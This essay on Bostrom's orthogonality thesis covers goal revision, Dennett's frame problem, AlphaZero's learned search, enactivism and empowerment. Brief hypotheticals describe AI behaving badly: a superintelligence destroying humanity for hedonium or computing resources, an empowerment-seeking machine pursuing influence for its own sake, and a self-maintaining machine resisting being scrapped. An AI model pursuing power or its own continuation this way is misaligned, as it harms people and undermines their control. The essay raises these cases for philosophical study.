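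An AI that obeyed the moral truth would not necessarily be safe for us either. Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, though they do not advocate it. Häggström recalls a possibility from Bostrom's book, that the true morality is to maximise pleasure. A superintelligence that acted on this would turn all the matter it could into "hedonium", the arrangement of matter that produces the most pleasure per kilogram and second. Human brains are very inefficient by this measure, so it would kill us. Bostrom suggested a compromise if people could still choose the AI's values, in which we keep the Milky Way and almost everything else becomes hedonium. According to *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, an AI that followed Kant's ethics would be less alarming because it would be obliged not to lie to us or kill us, but it would not necessarily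 care whether we flourished.

Häggström concludes that because the Tall Order might be true, an existential catastrophe is less likely but still possible. For example, suppose the risk would be 20 per cent if the Tall Order were false, and there is a one in four chance that it is true. Even if its being true removed the danger completely, the risk would still be 0.75 × 20 = 15 per cent.

### Where reflection might lead

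An AI might also revise its goals without discovering any moral truth. Häggström pictures a changing goal as a path that may have several resting points, or none. Even a single true morality could leave more than one resting point if it allowed ties between equally good actions.

Suppose that AlphaGo+++ begins to wonder why it cares about Go, decides that what it likes is solving hard problems, and ends up devoted to mathematics. A similar program that started out wanting to entertain its opponents might end up devoted to human happiness. Both would have reflected on and revised their goals, but only the second would care about us. An end's basin of attraction is the set of starting points that lead to it. Häggström says that if there are several possible ends, the designers' main task is to work out which are desirable and start the AI in the right basin.

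This possibility is a problem for Müller and Cannon as well as for the orthogonality thesis. In the online discussion, they said they assumed only that the results of reflection would not be random. But reflection that leads an agent to mathematics is not random either, and a superintelligence devoted to mathematics might want to turn the Earth into computers. They also acknowledged that they had no theory of how goals relate to each other or of whether an agent needs some fixed goal to judge anything.

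People change their goals, but how far this supports the idea that reflection leads to revision depends on why they do it. Bostrom suggests that we often let our final goals drift because we do not know precisely what they are. Häggström thinks that our flexibility may be a sign of confusion rather than intelligence. In his view, we try one aim in life after another until something suits us, whereas the maximiser has a definite goal. He admits that the closest human equivalent to its dedication is a drug addict who robs his mother to pay for the next dose.

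Dung suggests that our real final goals may be basic biological drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we do not revise. This is doubtful, because hunger strikers refuse food for a cause, and it would be odd to say that eating was their final goal all along. Dung also suggests that humans and AI systems may differ, so that intelligence and final goals are independent in machines but not in us. In that case, we can learn little about AlphaGo+++ from human examples, though we may learn more from them about a machine whose goals are as vague and conflicting as ours.

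There is some evidence that intelligence and morality are connected in people. Dung cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few of the great scientists and intellectuals of the twentieth century supported Nazi Germany, with Werner Heisenberg perhaps the most striking exception. But the Nazis persecuted many of these people, who did not need exceptional intelligence to oppose the regime.

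The philosopher Peter Railton offers a more general reason, which Dung also discusses. Railton suggests that learning to respond to ethically relevant features of a situation and learning to respond to other relevant features depend on each other. He bases this partly on evidence that psychopaths have cognitive deficits. If he is right, developers might not be able to remove an AI's moral sensitivity without seriously damaging its ability to solve problems. This is compatible with the orthogonality thesis as strictly stated, but it would make a highly intelligent and immoral machine unlikely.

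Dung replies that Railton's argument is about moral ability, and that an AI could have the ability without caring. To undermine the thesis, a critic would have to show that an agent cannot acquire certain problem-solving skills without having certain final goals. Railton's hypothesis may come closer to this than Dung allows, since psychopaths most obviously lack concern for other people. If a mind had to care about others in order to learn well, AlphaGo+++ could not have become so intelligent while caring only about Go. But the evidence comes from humans, who learn much of what they know from other people. A program that learns by playing millions of games against itself may not need to care about others.

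## Dennett's robots and the problem of relevance

Müller and Cannon think anyone who fears a purely instrumental AI has to explain how it could look beyond the narrow problem it was given and tell what matters in the wider world. Early AI researchers found it surprisingly hard to build a machine that could tell what was relevant to even a simple task. AIXI avoids this problem because it has unlimited time and can work through every possible future, but a real machine has to act before it has considered everything.

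Daniel Dennett's *Cognitive Wheels* (1984) illustrates the problem with a story about three robots. The first, R1, learns that its spare battery is in a locked room with a time bomb. It finds the key, sees that the battery is on a wagon, and pulls the wagon out. The bomb is on the wagon too. R1 knows this, but it has not worked out that pulling the wagon would bring the bomb out with the battery.

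The designers therefore build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans before acting. It proves that pulling the wagon out will not change the colour of the walls. The bomb explodes as the robot is starting to prove that the wheels will turn more times than there are wheels on the wagon.

The last robot, R2D1, can label each implication as relevant or irrelevant and ignore the irrelevant ones. It sits outside the room doing nothing. When the designers shout at it, it answers that it is busy ignoring thousands of implications and has to list each irrelevant one as soon as it finds it, and then the bomb goes off.

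All three robots have a clear goal, and R2D1 can also distinguish relevant implications from irrelevant ones. But it has to examine each implication before it can ignore it, so classifying them only adds to its work.

### The narrow frame problem and the broad one

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes coined the term "frame problem" in 1969 for a technical difficulty in logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* explains it with two rules: painting an object gives it a new colour, and moving an object gives it a new position. If we paint a red chair blue and then move it into the garden, we expect it to still be blue. The rules do not imply this, because they leave open the possibility that moving the chair changes its colour.

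A programmer can add a rule that moving things does not change their colour, and another that painting them does not change their position. Logicians call these rules frame axioms. A robot with M possible actions in a world with N properties needs almost M × N of them, because most actions leave most properties unchanged. With 100 actions and 1,000 properties, that is nearly 100,000 rules.

It would be much simpler to assume that nothing changes unless there is a reason to think it does. Classical logic cannot express this assumption, because adding a premise never removes a conclusion. If we later learn that the chair fell into a pot of green paint on its way to the garden, we have to withdraw the conclusion that it is still blue. Researchers have since developed logics that allow this, and the narrow problem is now more or less solved.

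A program also has to apply the assumption with care. Dennett describes making himself a turkey sandwich at midnight and carrying the plate to the table. A program that updates only what the description of the action mentions would repeat R1's mistake and conclude that the plate is on the table but the turkey is still in the kitchen.

Philosophers usually mean something broader by the frame problem. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, defines it as the difficulty of explaining how "non-magical systems" can respond to what is relevant when relevance depends on context. For a robot that takes a cup out of a cupboard to make tea, the relevant fact is that it can now fill the cup. If the robot is cleaning the cupboard, the patch of shelf where the cup stood is relevant instead, so no list of important facts about cups would work for both jobs.

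We could give the robot rules for recognising which job it is doing. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus objected that this leads to a regress, because the robot would have to recognise the situation by its relevant features, and which features are relevant depends on a wider situation that it would also have to recognise. The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that nothing could be ruled out in advance as irrelevant. He called the resulting problem of when to stop thinking "Hamlet's problem".

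Faster access to information does not help much. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a search engine takes only a fraction of a second to find every web page that mentions both bananas and mandolins, but the hard part is working out that these are the things to look up.

### Why a filter comes too late

The AI researcher Marvin Minsky argued that designers could not fix a logical reasoner by adding rules about relevance, because axioms in such a system permit further conclusions but cannot forbid any. If designers added axioms about relevance, the system would still derive all the same useless conclusions, along with statements that they are useless.

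Better knowledge would not solve the problem either. Dennett imagines that R1D1 knows the exact probability of every effect of its action, including 0.7864 that the wheels will make an audible noise, 0.999996 that the room will contain no live elephants, and 0.997 that the bomb will stay on the wagon. It still has to find the fact about the bomb among all the others before time runs out. A machine could therefore draw conclusions from evidence as well as AIXI does and still be useless in an emergency.

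Dennett says that a creature that could solve any problem given a million years would not be intelligent at all. One might dispute his use of the word, but R1D1 did lose its battery because it could not find the relevant facts in time. A machine with that flaw is less intelligent by Bostrom's definition too, so critics and defenders of the orthogonality thesis have no reason to disagree on this point.

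Minsky's argument shows that a relevance filter comes too late if it works on conclusions the machine has already drawn. It leaves open whether a designer could add a part that steers the reasoning from the start. Minsky himself and Roger Schank each proposed doing this by giving machines a stock of stereotyped situations. A robot with a restaurant stereotype would look for a menu and a waiter and take the rest for granted. Dennett thought this worked well until the world departed from the stereotype, when the machine would behave as stupidly as an insect whose instincts misfire. Its designers could patch each failure, but he thought the machine would need to learn from its own mistakes.

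### More games than electrons

Chess shows how quickly possibilities multiply. If a problem takes D steps with F choices at each, there are F^D possible sequences. Petersonsphere's *Combinatorial Explosion*, a set of notes on the work of the cognitive scientist John Vervaeke, takes a typical game to have 60 turns with 30 possible moves at each. That makes 30^60, or about 4.2 × 10^88, possible games, which is about four billion times one estimate of the number of electrons in the universe (10^79).

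A program that checked 60 million games a second would need about 2 × 10^73 years to check them all. Faster computers barely help, because each further turn multiplies the work by 30. A computer a thousand times as fast could look only about two turns further ahead in the same time.

The figure overstates how much a sensible program has to examine. Different orders of moves often lead to the same position, and a program can safely skip a line of play once it has proved that another is at least as good. At best, skipping lines reduces the number to roughly its square root, about 2 × 10^44. That is still far too many to examine, so any good player has to ignore most of the possibilities without being certain that they are bad.

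Vervaeke, Lillicrap and Richards (2012), in *Relevance Realization and the Emerging Framework in Cognitive Science*, call this ability relevance realization. They argue that it is becoming "the criterion of the cognitive", the feature that marks a process as cognition. They compare relevance to fitness in biology. Thick fur makes an animal fit in the Arctic but not in the Sahara, and no trait makes an animal fit everywhere, but biologists can still explain how animals become fit. Vervaeke and his co-authors likewise look for the processes by which a mind keeps adjusting what it attends to, and do not try to define relevance.

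Their main idea is that pairs of processes with opposite tendencies restrain each other. In a lecture transcribed in Petersonsphere's *Ep. 31 Awakening from the Meaning Crisis*, Vervaeke compares this to the part of the nervous system that controls arousal. One branch rouses the body and the other calms it, and together they keep it about as alert as the situation requires. In thinking, the most important pair is efficiency and resilience. An efficient mind uses little effort on usual cases, while a resilient one keeps something in reserve for unusual ones.

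For example, the emergency doctor could ask every patient with a headache the same three questions. These would settle most cases quickly, but one day she would miss a case of carbon monoxide poisoning. If she asked forty questions instead, she would catch the poisoning, but the queue would grow and somebody in it might come to harm. On a quiet night she has time for a few more questions. If three people from the same house come in with headaches, she should ask about their boiler at once, however busy she is.

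There are other pairs like this, such as carrying on with what has worked and trying something new. *Rationality and Relevance Realization* adds that nobody can find the best balance in advance, so an organism has to keep finding it as its circumstances change.

This describes what a solution would look like more than it provides one. A doctor who follows the advice to balance efficiency against resilience still wouldn't know to ask about the boiler. The right balance also depends on what she is trying to do. Forty questions are too many if she wants to treat everyone in the waiting room, but they might be too few if she were collecting data for a study of headaches. So a mind apparently needs a goal to judge what is relevant, though it can do without a fixed definition of relevance.

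### What is worth thinking about

Newell and Simon (1976), two of the founders of AI, said in a lecture that intelligence in a system with limited resources consists in "making wise choices of what to do next". One of those choices is whether to go on thinking. We can treat it like any other decision, by comparing the likely benefit of more thinking with the resources it would use.

Suppose a chess player thinks that move A gives her a 60 per cent chance of winning and move B a 55 per cent chance. If she spends another minute on B, she thinks there is a one in five chance that she will find a strong attack, which would raise B to 80 per cent. Otherwise B would turn out slightly worse than it looks, and she would play A. Her chance of winning if she thinks first is 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 60 = 64 per cent, so the extra minute adds 4 percentage points.

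With an hour left on her clock, she loses almost nothing by thinking for another minute, so she should. With two minutes left, using that minute might lose her 10 points later in the game, so she should play A immediately. If nothing she could discover would raise B above 59 per cent, she should not spend any time on it, because she would play A anyway.

This calculation also takes time. A player who made it for every possible line of thought would be in R2D1's position, and deciding whether to make it would start another regress. Human beings have limited minds too, and often overlook things. Fodor argued that this excuses a machine for drawing the line in the wrong place but does not explain how it draws a line at all. A quick guess about what deserves attention has to come before any careful weighing of whether more thought is worth the time.

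### How AlphaZero narrows its search

AlphaZero, which Vervaeke's co-author Timothy Lillicrap also worked on, learns to make such guesses. As Silver, Hubert and colleagues explain in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (2018), a neural network takes a board position and outputs a policy and a value. The policy gives every possible move a probability, which serves as a guess about how much attention the move deserves. The value estimates the result, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.

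AlphaZero then explores possible continuations. It favours moves that have a high probability, have led to good values so far, or have not yet been tried much. Suppose the policy puts nearly all the probability on three moves out of 30 at each turn. Over six turns, there are 3^6 = 729 continuations that use only those moves, compared with 30^6 = 729 million in all. AlphaZero also saves work by using the value to evaluate a position without playing to the end of the game.

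The preference for neglected moves lets AlphaZero revise its first guess. In one game, it considered advancing a pawn to the square c6, but after further search it advanced a different pawn to d5. This is a simple trade-off between efficiency and resilience, since the program searches mostly where it expects to find something good but spends some effort elsewhere.

Nobody tells the network which moves matter. It begins with random guesses and learns from games that the program plays against itself. After these games, training adjusts the network to reduce the quantity

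l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the actual result and v is the value the network predicted. If the network predicted 0.2 and the program won, the first term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64, and training pushes the prediction up. In the second term, p is the policy and π is the share of its search that the program gave to each move. If the policy gave a move 5 per cent and the search gave it 60 per cent, training raises the 5 per cent. The last term keeps the network's internal numbers, θ, from growing too large.

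The network thus learns to quickly identify moves that the search took much longer to find. The next search starts from better guesses and finds still better moves, which the network then learns.

Silver and colleagues tested AlphaZero against Stockfish, a conventional chess engine that had won the 2016 computer championship. Stockfish examined about 60 million positions a second and AlphaZero about 60,000. In 1,000 games AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. It still beat Stockfish with a tenth of the thinking time, when it examined about one position for every 10,000 of Stockfish's. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) write in *AlphaZero* that a human grandmaster examines only hundreds of positions before a move, compared with tens of thousands for AlphaZero and tens of millions for the best conventional engines.

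These numbers do not show that AlphaZero did a thousandth of the computing, because it ran a large neural network on each position and the two programs used different hardware. AlphaZero also did much of the computing needed to judge relevance before the match, when it trained for about nine hours while 5,000 specialised chips generated practice games.

Stockfish did not try everything either. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes its many ways of skipping unpromising lines, one of which relies on knowing the most an evaluation could change. But people designed these using what they knew about chess, whereas AlphaZero started with only the rules of the game.

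AlphaZero's goal stayed the same throughout, because nothing it learned could change how games were scored (−1, 0 or +1). But it did learn new instrumental goals. Chess players traditionally give each piece a number of points and try to stay ahead on points, while AlphaZero often gave up pieces for an advantage much later in the game.

Suppose DeepMind had reversed the scores, so that a loss counted as +1 and a win as −1. The formula refers only to numbers, so the same training should have produced a network that picked out chances to get its own king checkmated. It would have learned in the same way to treat completely different things as relevant. This is what the orthogonality thesis would lead us to expect, at least for goals that a machine can get frequent feedback on.

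This example is limited evidence for two reasons. First, AlphaZero cannot revise its goal, so, like AIXI, it cannot show what a machine would do if it could. Second, critics of AI have long objected that its successes came in settings where the facts that might matter were fixed in advance. Chess is such a setting, and AlphaZero never has to look for relevant facts beyond the game, as Dennett's robots must in their surroundings. Its judgement does not even carry over to other games. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network that has learned chess cannot play Go well, although the same training method works for both.

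### The foot soldier and the general

Müller and Cannon would say that AlphaZero is like a foot soldier, who has orders and looks for good ways to carry them out. He may have to think hard, but his problem remains roughly to fight and stay alive. The general has to keep working out what the problem is. As the battle changes, a hill that mattered in the morning may not matter by noon, and she may decide to lose the battle to win the war. Müller and Cannon object that describing both as simply solving problems misses the difference between working within one frame and moving between many.

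The difference is real but seems to be one of degree, because outside a game even following orders requires some of the general's ability. A soldier ordered to guard a bridge has to notice which sounds might be an ambush and realise that his orders no longer make sense if the bridge collapses. R1 had a simpler task and failed because it took too narrow a view.

McCarthy's version of an old puzzle shows that considering more possibilities is not always better. Three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. Someone suggests that they walk half a mile upstream and use the bridge. When we say that there is no bridge, he suggests a helicopter, and when we tell him the solution, he objects that the boat might leak. He has misunderstood what kind of answer we want. But a general who had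 to get her army across a real river would want to know about a bridge upstream. Whether it is intelligent to look beyond the stated problem therefore depends on one's goal.

A defender of the orthogonality thesis can explain the general's behavior in the same way. Müller and Cannon themselves say that she redefines the problem to win the war. When she retreats, she gives up an instrumental goal because it no longer serves her final one, just as Ana gave up carpentry when the shop looked more reliable. A machine whose only final goal was to win wars would have good reason to develop the same skill.

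Müller and Cannon might answer that the general can go up another level and ask whether the war is worth winning. Real generals sometimes do, and one might make peace because winning would kill too many people. But if she had always cared about those people, winning was never her final goal. A general who cared only about winning could take the same wider view and see how many people would die, but she would treat the number as information about the strength of her army.

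The defender should not use this reply too freely. Insisting that every general who makes peace must have had a deeper goal all along is circular in the same way as Häggström's answer to Lindenfors. Some people may come to care about something new because they have seen more of the situation. The example of the general shows that an agent can keep one final goal while repeatedly redefining its problems, but not that every agent would.

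So judging relevance is part of solving problems. But to draw a conclusion about final goals from this, a critic would have to show that only agents with certain final goals can judge relevance well.

Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) defend a claim of this kind in *Naturalizing relevance realization*. They agree that what is relevant to an agent depends on its goals, but they think only living things have goals of their own, because only living things have to keep themselves in existence. They also argue that no algorithm can fully capture how organisms judge relevance. On their view, AlphaZero never faced the problem of relevance, because the rules of chess already settle what can matter. If they are right, an agent cannot judge relevance for itself unless it has a stake in staying alive, and Bostrom's two axes are less independent than they look.

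## The bacterium in a sugar gradient

Single cells are the simplest agents with a stake in staying alive, and enactivists often use a bacterium swimming towards sugar to explain where problems come from. The gut bacterium *E. coli* is too short to usefully compare the amount of sugar at its two ends, so as it swims it compares the current amount with the amount a few seconds earlier. It swims in a fairly straight line for about a second, tumbles, and sets off again in a random direction. If the amount of sugar is rising, it swims for longer before it tumbles.

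Suppose the bacterium swims 20 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) a second, in runs that last 1.5 seconds when the sugar is increasing and 1 second when it is not. One run straight up the gradient and one straight down leave it 10 micrometres closer to the sugar, although it never chose a direction.

Jaeger and colleagues count this as a very simple kind of anticipation. The bacterium's ancestors usually found food by swimming towards more sugar, so the habit amounts to an expectation, even though the bacterium has no intentions or awareness. The expectation can be wrong, for example if the water also contains a toxin.

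Whether sugar is food depends on the organism. A chemist studying a sugar molecule on its own could find out its mass and shape, but not that it is food. It is food for the bacterium because the bacterium's metabolism can break it down for energy. In a pot of jam, the same sugar is harmful because it is so concentrated that it draws water out of bacteria. Enactivists conclude that the bacterium's way of living divides its surroundings into better and worse places or, in their phrase, "brings forth" a world.

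On a modest reading, this means only that sugar is food in relation to an organism, which hardly anyone disputes. Thompson (2025), in *Enaction as the bringing forth of worlds*, defends the bolder claim that there is no ready-made world for organisms to perceive, because perceivers and their worlds constitute each other. Thompson points out that species see such different colours that we cannot match one animal's colours to another's, and that organisms physically change their surroundings when they build nests and dams. One can accept both facts and still think the sugar was there before the bacterium. The modest reading is enough for an argument about goals, since it already makes the value of sugar depend on what the organism needs.

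### From self-production to sense-making

Enactivists explain these needs by starting from autopoiesis, the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela's term for self-production. A bacterium's enzymes make the materials for its membrane, and the membrane keeps the enzymes close enough together to work. The bacterium therefore makes itself, unlike a car factory, which makes cars but relies on other factories for its machines. Jaeger and colleagues do not count a candle flame as self-producing because it manufactures no parts, even though it keeps itself going for a while.

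Self-production is also precarious. A stone stays a stone without doing anything, but a bacterium's parts keep breaking down, and it will fall apart unless it keeps replacing them. Enactivists think this risk is enough to make some things good for the bacterium and others bad for it, whatever an observer may think.

In 2005 the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo pointed out that this account explains the difference between a living bacterium and a dead one, but not how one living bacterium can be doing better than another. Suppose that a bacterium dies when its energy store reaches zero. One bacterium has 90 units and is gaining one a minute, while another has 10 units and is losing one a minute. Both are producing themselves, so if self-production were all that mattered, they would be doing equally well until the second one died ten minutes later.

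Di Paolo therefore added adaptivity, the ability to detect a drift towards the limit and act before reaching it. An adaptive bacterium with a shrinking energy store might tumble sooner and try another direction. Jaeger and colleagues cite a simple computer model by Egbert and Barandiaran, which has a zone where a system is dying but still alive for a while. Adaptivity is most useful in that zone, because the system still has time to act. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Enactivism*, enactivists who build on autopoiesis now think the original idea is at most necessary, not sufficient, for important kinds of cognition.

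An adaptive organism can treat its surroundings as better or worse for its continued existence, which enactivists call sense-making. The bacterium has to find sugar because it uses up energy and must replace it, not because anyone assigned it that problem.

In *The Embodied Mind*, the founding book of enactivism, Varela, Thompson and Rosch (1991) objected that cognitive scientists treated thinking as solving problems in an area already defined for the thinker. This works for chess, but a robot driving through a city might have to consider pedestrians, the weather or local driving customs, and they thought the list could be endless. They described intelligence as "the capacity to enter into a shared world of significance" rather than the capacity to solve a problem. In their view, the greatest ability of living minds is to pose the questions that matter at each moment.

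Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities, so machines can handle much of what makes driving open-ended. But the taxis do not decide where to go, and it does not matter to them whether they arrive.

Varela and colleagues left open whether machines could be intelligent in their sense. They considered Rodney Brooks's work on robots at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology one of the most promising approaches to AI. His robots had separate layers of control for avoiding objects, wandering and exploring, but no central plan. Varela and colleagues noted, however, that the robots had a purpose only from an observer's point of view. Later enactivists want to say that the bacterium's purpose is its own.

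### Turning a situation into a problem

Jaeger and colleagues apply their claim about the limits of algorithms even to the bacterium. They call a setting like chess a "small world", and one in which nobody could list all the possible features and moves a "large world". Their argument has five premises:

- Organisms live in a large world, so nobody can list in advance everything that might matter to them.
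- An agent cannot solve a problem by following rules until it has turned its ill-defined situation into a well-defined problem, with a goal, some options and a limited set of relevant facts.
- If the agent used rules to do this, those rules would need a well-defined problem of their own, and so on without end.
- An algorithm can only follow rules within a frame that somebody has supplied. If it has several frames and a rule for choosing between them, these just make up one larger frame.
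- Organisms nevertheless turn ill-defined situations into well-defined problems all the time.

They conclude that organisms do not do this by computation, although a computer may imitate parts of it.

The second premise is plausible. The doctor in the emergency department can calculate how many nurses she needs only after deciding that the crowded waiting room is a staffing problem and not, for example, a shortage of beds upstairs. The third premise is essentially the regress that Dreyfus described.

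The first premise is harder to apply to the bacterium. *E. coli* guides its swimming with only a handful of receptor types, and it responds by changing how soon it tumbles. Its frame looks almost as fixed as AlphaZero's. Jaeger and colleagues themselves say that it has few possible courses of action and very little flexibility, and that its habits come from trial and error over countless generations. The individual bacterium therefore inherited its frame from natural selection. If that frame can still be the bacterium's own, it is unclear why a machine's frame could not be its own after training.

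Jaeger and colleagues could reply that evolution creates new possibilities, such as new receptors and ways of life, that nobody could have listed beforehand. This makes the argument more convincing for a whole lineage than for one bacterium. But the argument was supposed to show that each organism solves a problem that no machine faces.

The premise about algorithms is also disputed. A program needs a precise description, but the description need not mention the things the program deals with. For example, a program that learns from photographs works with numbers for the brightness of each pixel. Its programmers choose how to store the numbers and how the program learns from them, but they do not have to tell it what a cat is. Jaeger and colleagues answer that the programmers still supplied a frame, though indirectly. But in that loose sense, the laws of chemistry also supply a frame for the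 bacterium.

They compare their conclusion to Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which imply that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unproved. This is only an analogy, because nobody has proved a similar result about judging relevance, and Gödel's theorems do not show that living things escape the limits of formal systems.

The case also draws on the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who argued that no algorithm could completely capture the circular organisation of a cell. Mossio and colleagues showed in 2009 that a standard formalism from computer science can simulate Rosen's model. Jaeger and colleagues accept this, but say the important question is whether we can completely formalise an organism, not whether we can compute it. They point to a "starting problem" in real cells. Each of the main processes needs the others to be running already, so none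 can come first. The processes also have to physically build one another, which they don't do in a simulation.

This is a good point about cells, but it may not matter for intelligence. Although a program that simulates digestion doesn't digest food, one that simulates an accountant produces accounts that people can use. If a machine could imitate the judgement of relevance well enough to run a hospital or win a war, it would have the skill that Bostrom means by intelligence. Jaeger and colleagues expect imitations to fall short, and call the hope of purely algorithmic systems that think and act like people a "pipe dream". But their argument is only that something will always be missing, and that might make little difference to what the machine can do.

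### Giving a machine a stake

Jaeger and colleagues also argue that machines have no goals of their own because machines do not have to keep themselves in existence. In their view, the rewards used to train a machine do not count as its own goals, because somebody else chose what to reward.

Some researchers have responded by trying to give machines something at stake. *The Problem of Meaning* (Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese, 2022) discusses an enactivist proposal to build machines with self-sustaining patterns of sensing and moving, in the hope that these could provide values and norms. *Does Empowerment Maximisation Allow for Enactive Artificial Agents?* (Guckelsberger and Salge, 2016) instead proposes using a quantity called empowerment.

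Empowerment is the amount of influence that an agent has over its own future, as far as the agent can perceive it. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction that Salge co-wrote, defines it as the channel capacity between an agent's actions and its later sensor readings:

empowerment = the maximum, over all ways of choosing actions, of I(A; S′)

Here A is the action, S′ is the later sensor reading, and I(A; S′) is the mutual information between them, or how much we could learn about the action from the reading. If every action has a definite result, empowerment is log₂ of the number of results the agent can tell apart.

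Suppose a robot on a grid can try to move north, south, east or west. In the open, it can reach four squares that its sensors can distinguish, so its empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. At the end of a corridor, walls block three of the moves, so it can only stay where it is or go back, and its empowerment is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. If its battery is flat, every action has the same result and its empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0. A robot that sought high empowerment and looked far enough ahead would therefore leave the corridor and recharge before its battery ran out, even if nobody had told it to avoid a flat battery.

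The number of actions does not by itself determine an agent's empowerment. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) describes an agent with 100 actions, 99 of which have the same result. If the agent chose among them at random, its readings would nearly always be the same and carry only about 0.08 bits of information about its actions. Its empowerment is 1 bit, because empowerment measures the influence the agent could have, and it could choose the unusual action half the time. The agent need not actually behave this way.

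Guckelsberger and Salge suggest that empowerment is a truly intrinsic source of value. They argue that an agent whose existence was precarious could use it to tell which features of its surroundings were relevant to its own identity. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) points out that the formula contains no goal. But a designer still has to make the machine seek high empowerment and decide how far ahead it should look, and may also have to decide what it should try to control. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) explains that an agent need not care about every part of its future, so the calculation includes a sensor that selects certain parts. If the robot's sensor registered only its position, setting fire to the curtains would not affect its empowerment unless the fire blocked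 its movement.

Empowerment also gives an agent a reason to have options but no reason to use them. The robot is like a person who saves all her life so that she could buy almost anything, and then buys nothing. A defender of the orthogonality thesis can treat empowerment as one more utility function. It isn't a very reassuring one, because this machine would seek influence for its own sake, and many people who worry about AI fear that machines will seek influence even as a means to other goals.

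Rafiee and Sutton (2026) are more cautious about goals in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*. Richard Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, and he and Rafiee urge AI researchers to adopt enactive ideas, including the idea that we perceive by acting. For example, we turn our heads to find out where a sound is coming from and run a finger over cloth to feel its texture. They contrast this with a system that has learned the usual sequence of a traffic light by watching. It can predict the next colour but has not learned what to do if the light breaks.

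Rafiee and Sutton distinguish between a system's ability to judge its own success and the source of its standard for success. A thermostat can detect that a room is too cold, but someone else chose the target temperature. A reinforcement learner can judge whether a long series of actions succeeded, but its criteria "remain externally defined" by the reward function. Some methods reduce this dependence by rewarding a machine for getting better at predicting or controlling its surroundings. Rafiee and Sutton conclude that no machine yet has autonomy in the full enactive sense, in which the standards come from the agent's own organisation.

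Unlike Jaeger and colleagues, they do not say that this is impossible. They ask what self-maintenance would mean for a machine, and mention a charged battery, intact hardware and learned skills as possible answers. The choice would make a large difference. A machine that maintained its hardware would have reason to avoid being scrapped, but one that maintained only its skills might not if they had already been copied to another machine.

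### From staying alive to proving theorems

Enactivism may explain why a bacterium seeks sugar, but it is harder to see how the need to stay alive could produce a goal such as proving a theorem. A mathematician might spend ten years on a theorem that nobody will ever use, often forgetting to eat, even though she would have lived longer in another job.

Varela and colleagues say that evolution permits any action that does not threaten the survival of the organism or its lineage. On this view, survival doesn't determine which of the permitted ways of life an organism follows. This explains how mathematicians can exist, but not why Sofia wants to prove this theorem. Including the lineage also complicates the idea that an organism's norms come from maintaining itself. A Pacific salmon swims upstream to spawn, which continues its lineage but kills the salmon.

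Enactivists have a fuller answer. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Di Paolo and others recognise self-regulating patterns in our actions, perceptions and relationships as well as in our bodies. Sofia's working habits, her friendships with other mathematicians and her sense of who she is may sustain one another. If she gave up the proof, she would stay alive, but this way of life might collapse. Jaeger and colleagues admit in a note that nobody yet fully understands how the norm of staying alive relates to other norms.

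This answer makes the theory more believable as an account of human goals, but a weaker objection to the orthogonality thesis. If any self-sustaining way of life can have its own norms, very many goals are possible. A man whose habits, friendships and pride all revolve around his paperclip collection would have such norms just as Sofia does.

One might also object that self-maintenance is just another final goal that the agent did not choose. Jaeger and colleagues say that organisms set their own goals, but a bacterium cannot decide whether to pursue survival. An enactivist can answer that the goal is still the bacterium's own in a way that a thermostat's temperature setting is not. A bacterium soon ceases to exist if it stops maintaining itself, whereas a thermostat is still a thermostat after we turn it down from 20 degrees to 15.

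This is a real difference in where the goals come from, but the bacterium still doesn't reflect on whether its final goal is worth having. It judges relevance only in a minimal sense, by responding to sugar and ignoring much else. Bostrom's thesis is about which goals an agent could have, wherever they came from.

A third objection is that we can explain everything the bacterium does in functional terms, meaning by what its parts do rather than what they are made of. An engineer would say that it has a quantity to keep within limits, a sensor that detects changes, and a way of correcting them. In the 1960s the biologist Julius Adler found that strains of *E. coli* that cannot digest the sugar galactose still swim towards it. This suggests that the bacterium responds to whatever fits its receptors, whether or not it is food. Enactivists can say that the bacterium is making a mistake, since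 galactose does nothing for that strain. But the engineer can explain the swimming without saying that galactose means anything to the bacterium.

If the functional description is complete, a robot that monitored and repaired itself would also be making sense of its world. Enactivists can reply that the robot is not precarious, because it could sit in a cupboard for a year with a flat battery and work again after charging, while a starved bacterium falls apart. But living things are not always so precarious either, since some bacteria form spores that survive for years with almost no activity. If engineers built a robot that had to replace its own decaying parts, the difference would largely disappear. Enactivists would then have to accept that a machine could have goals of its own, or explain why being alive requires something more.

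### The kind of being and its level of intelligence

An agent's goals could depend on what kind of being it is, as enactivists claim, without depending on how intelligent it is. On their account, a bacterium, a crow and Sofia all have a stake in staying alive, though they differ enormously in intelligence. Equally clever people with similar bodies may devote themselves to mathematics, medicine or fraud. Both examples are consistent with the orthogonality thesis.

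If every genuine agent must care about its own survival, Bostrom's graph of intelligence and final goals has no agents, at any level of intelligence, whose goals exclude this concern. The phrase "more or less any final goal" would then be an exaggeration, since no agent could care only about paperclips. But each of the remaining goals could still be combined with almost any level of intelligence. Someone who accepted this could also say that a machine making paperclips only behaves as if it had a goal, but the machine would do the same harm to people if it turned their planet into factories.

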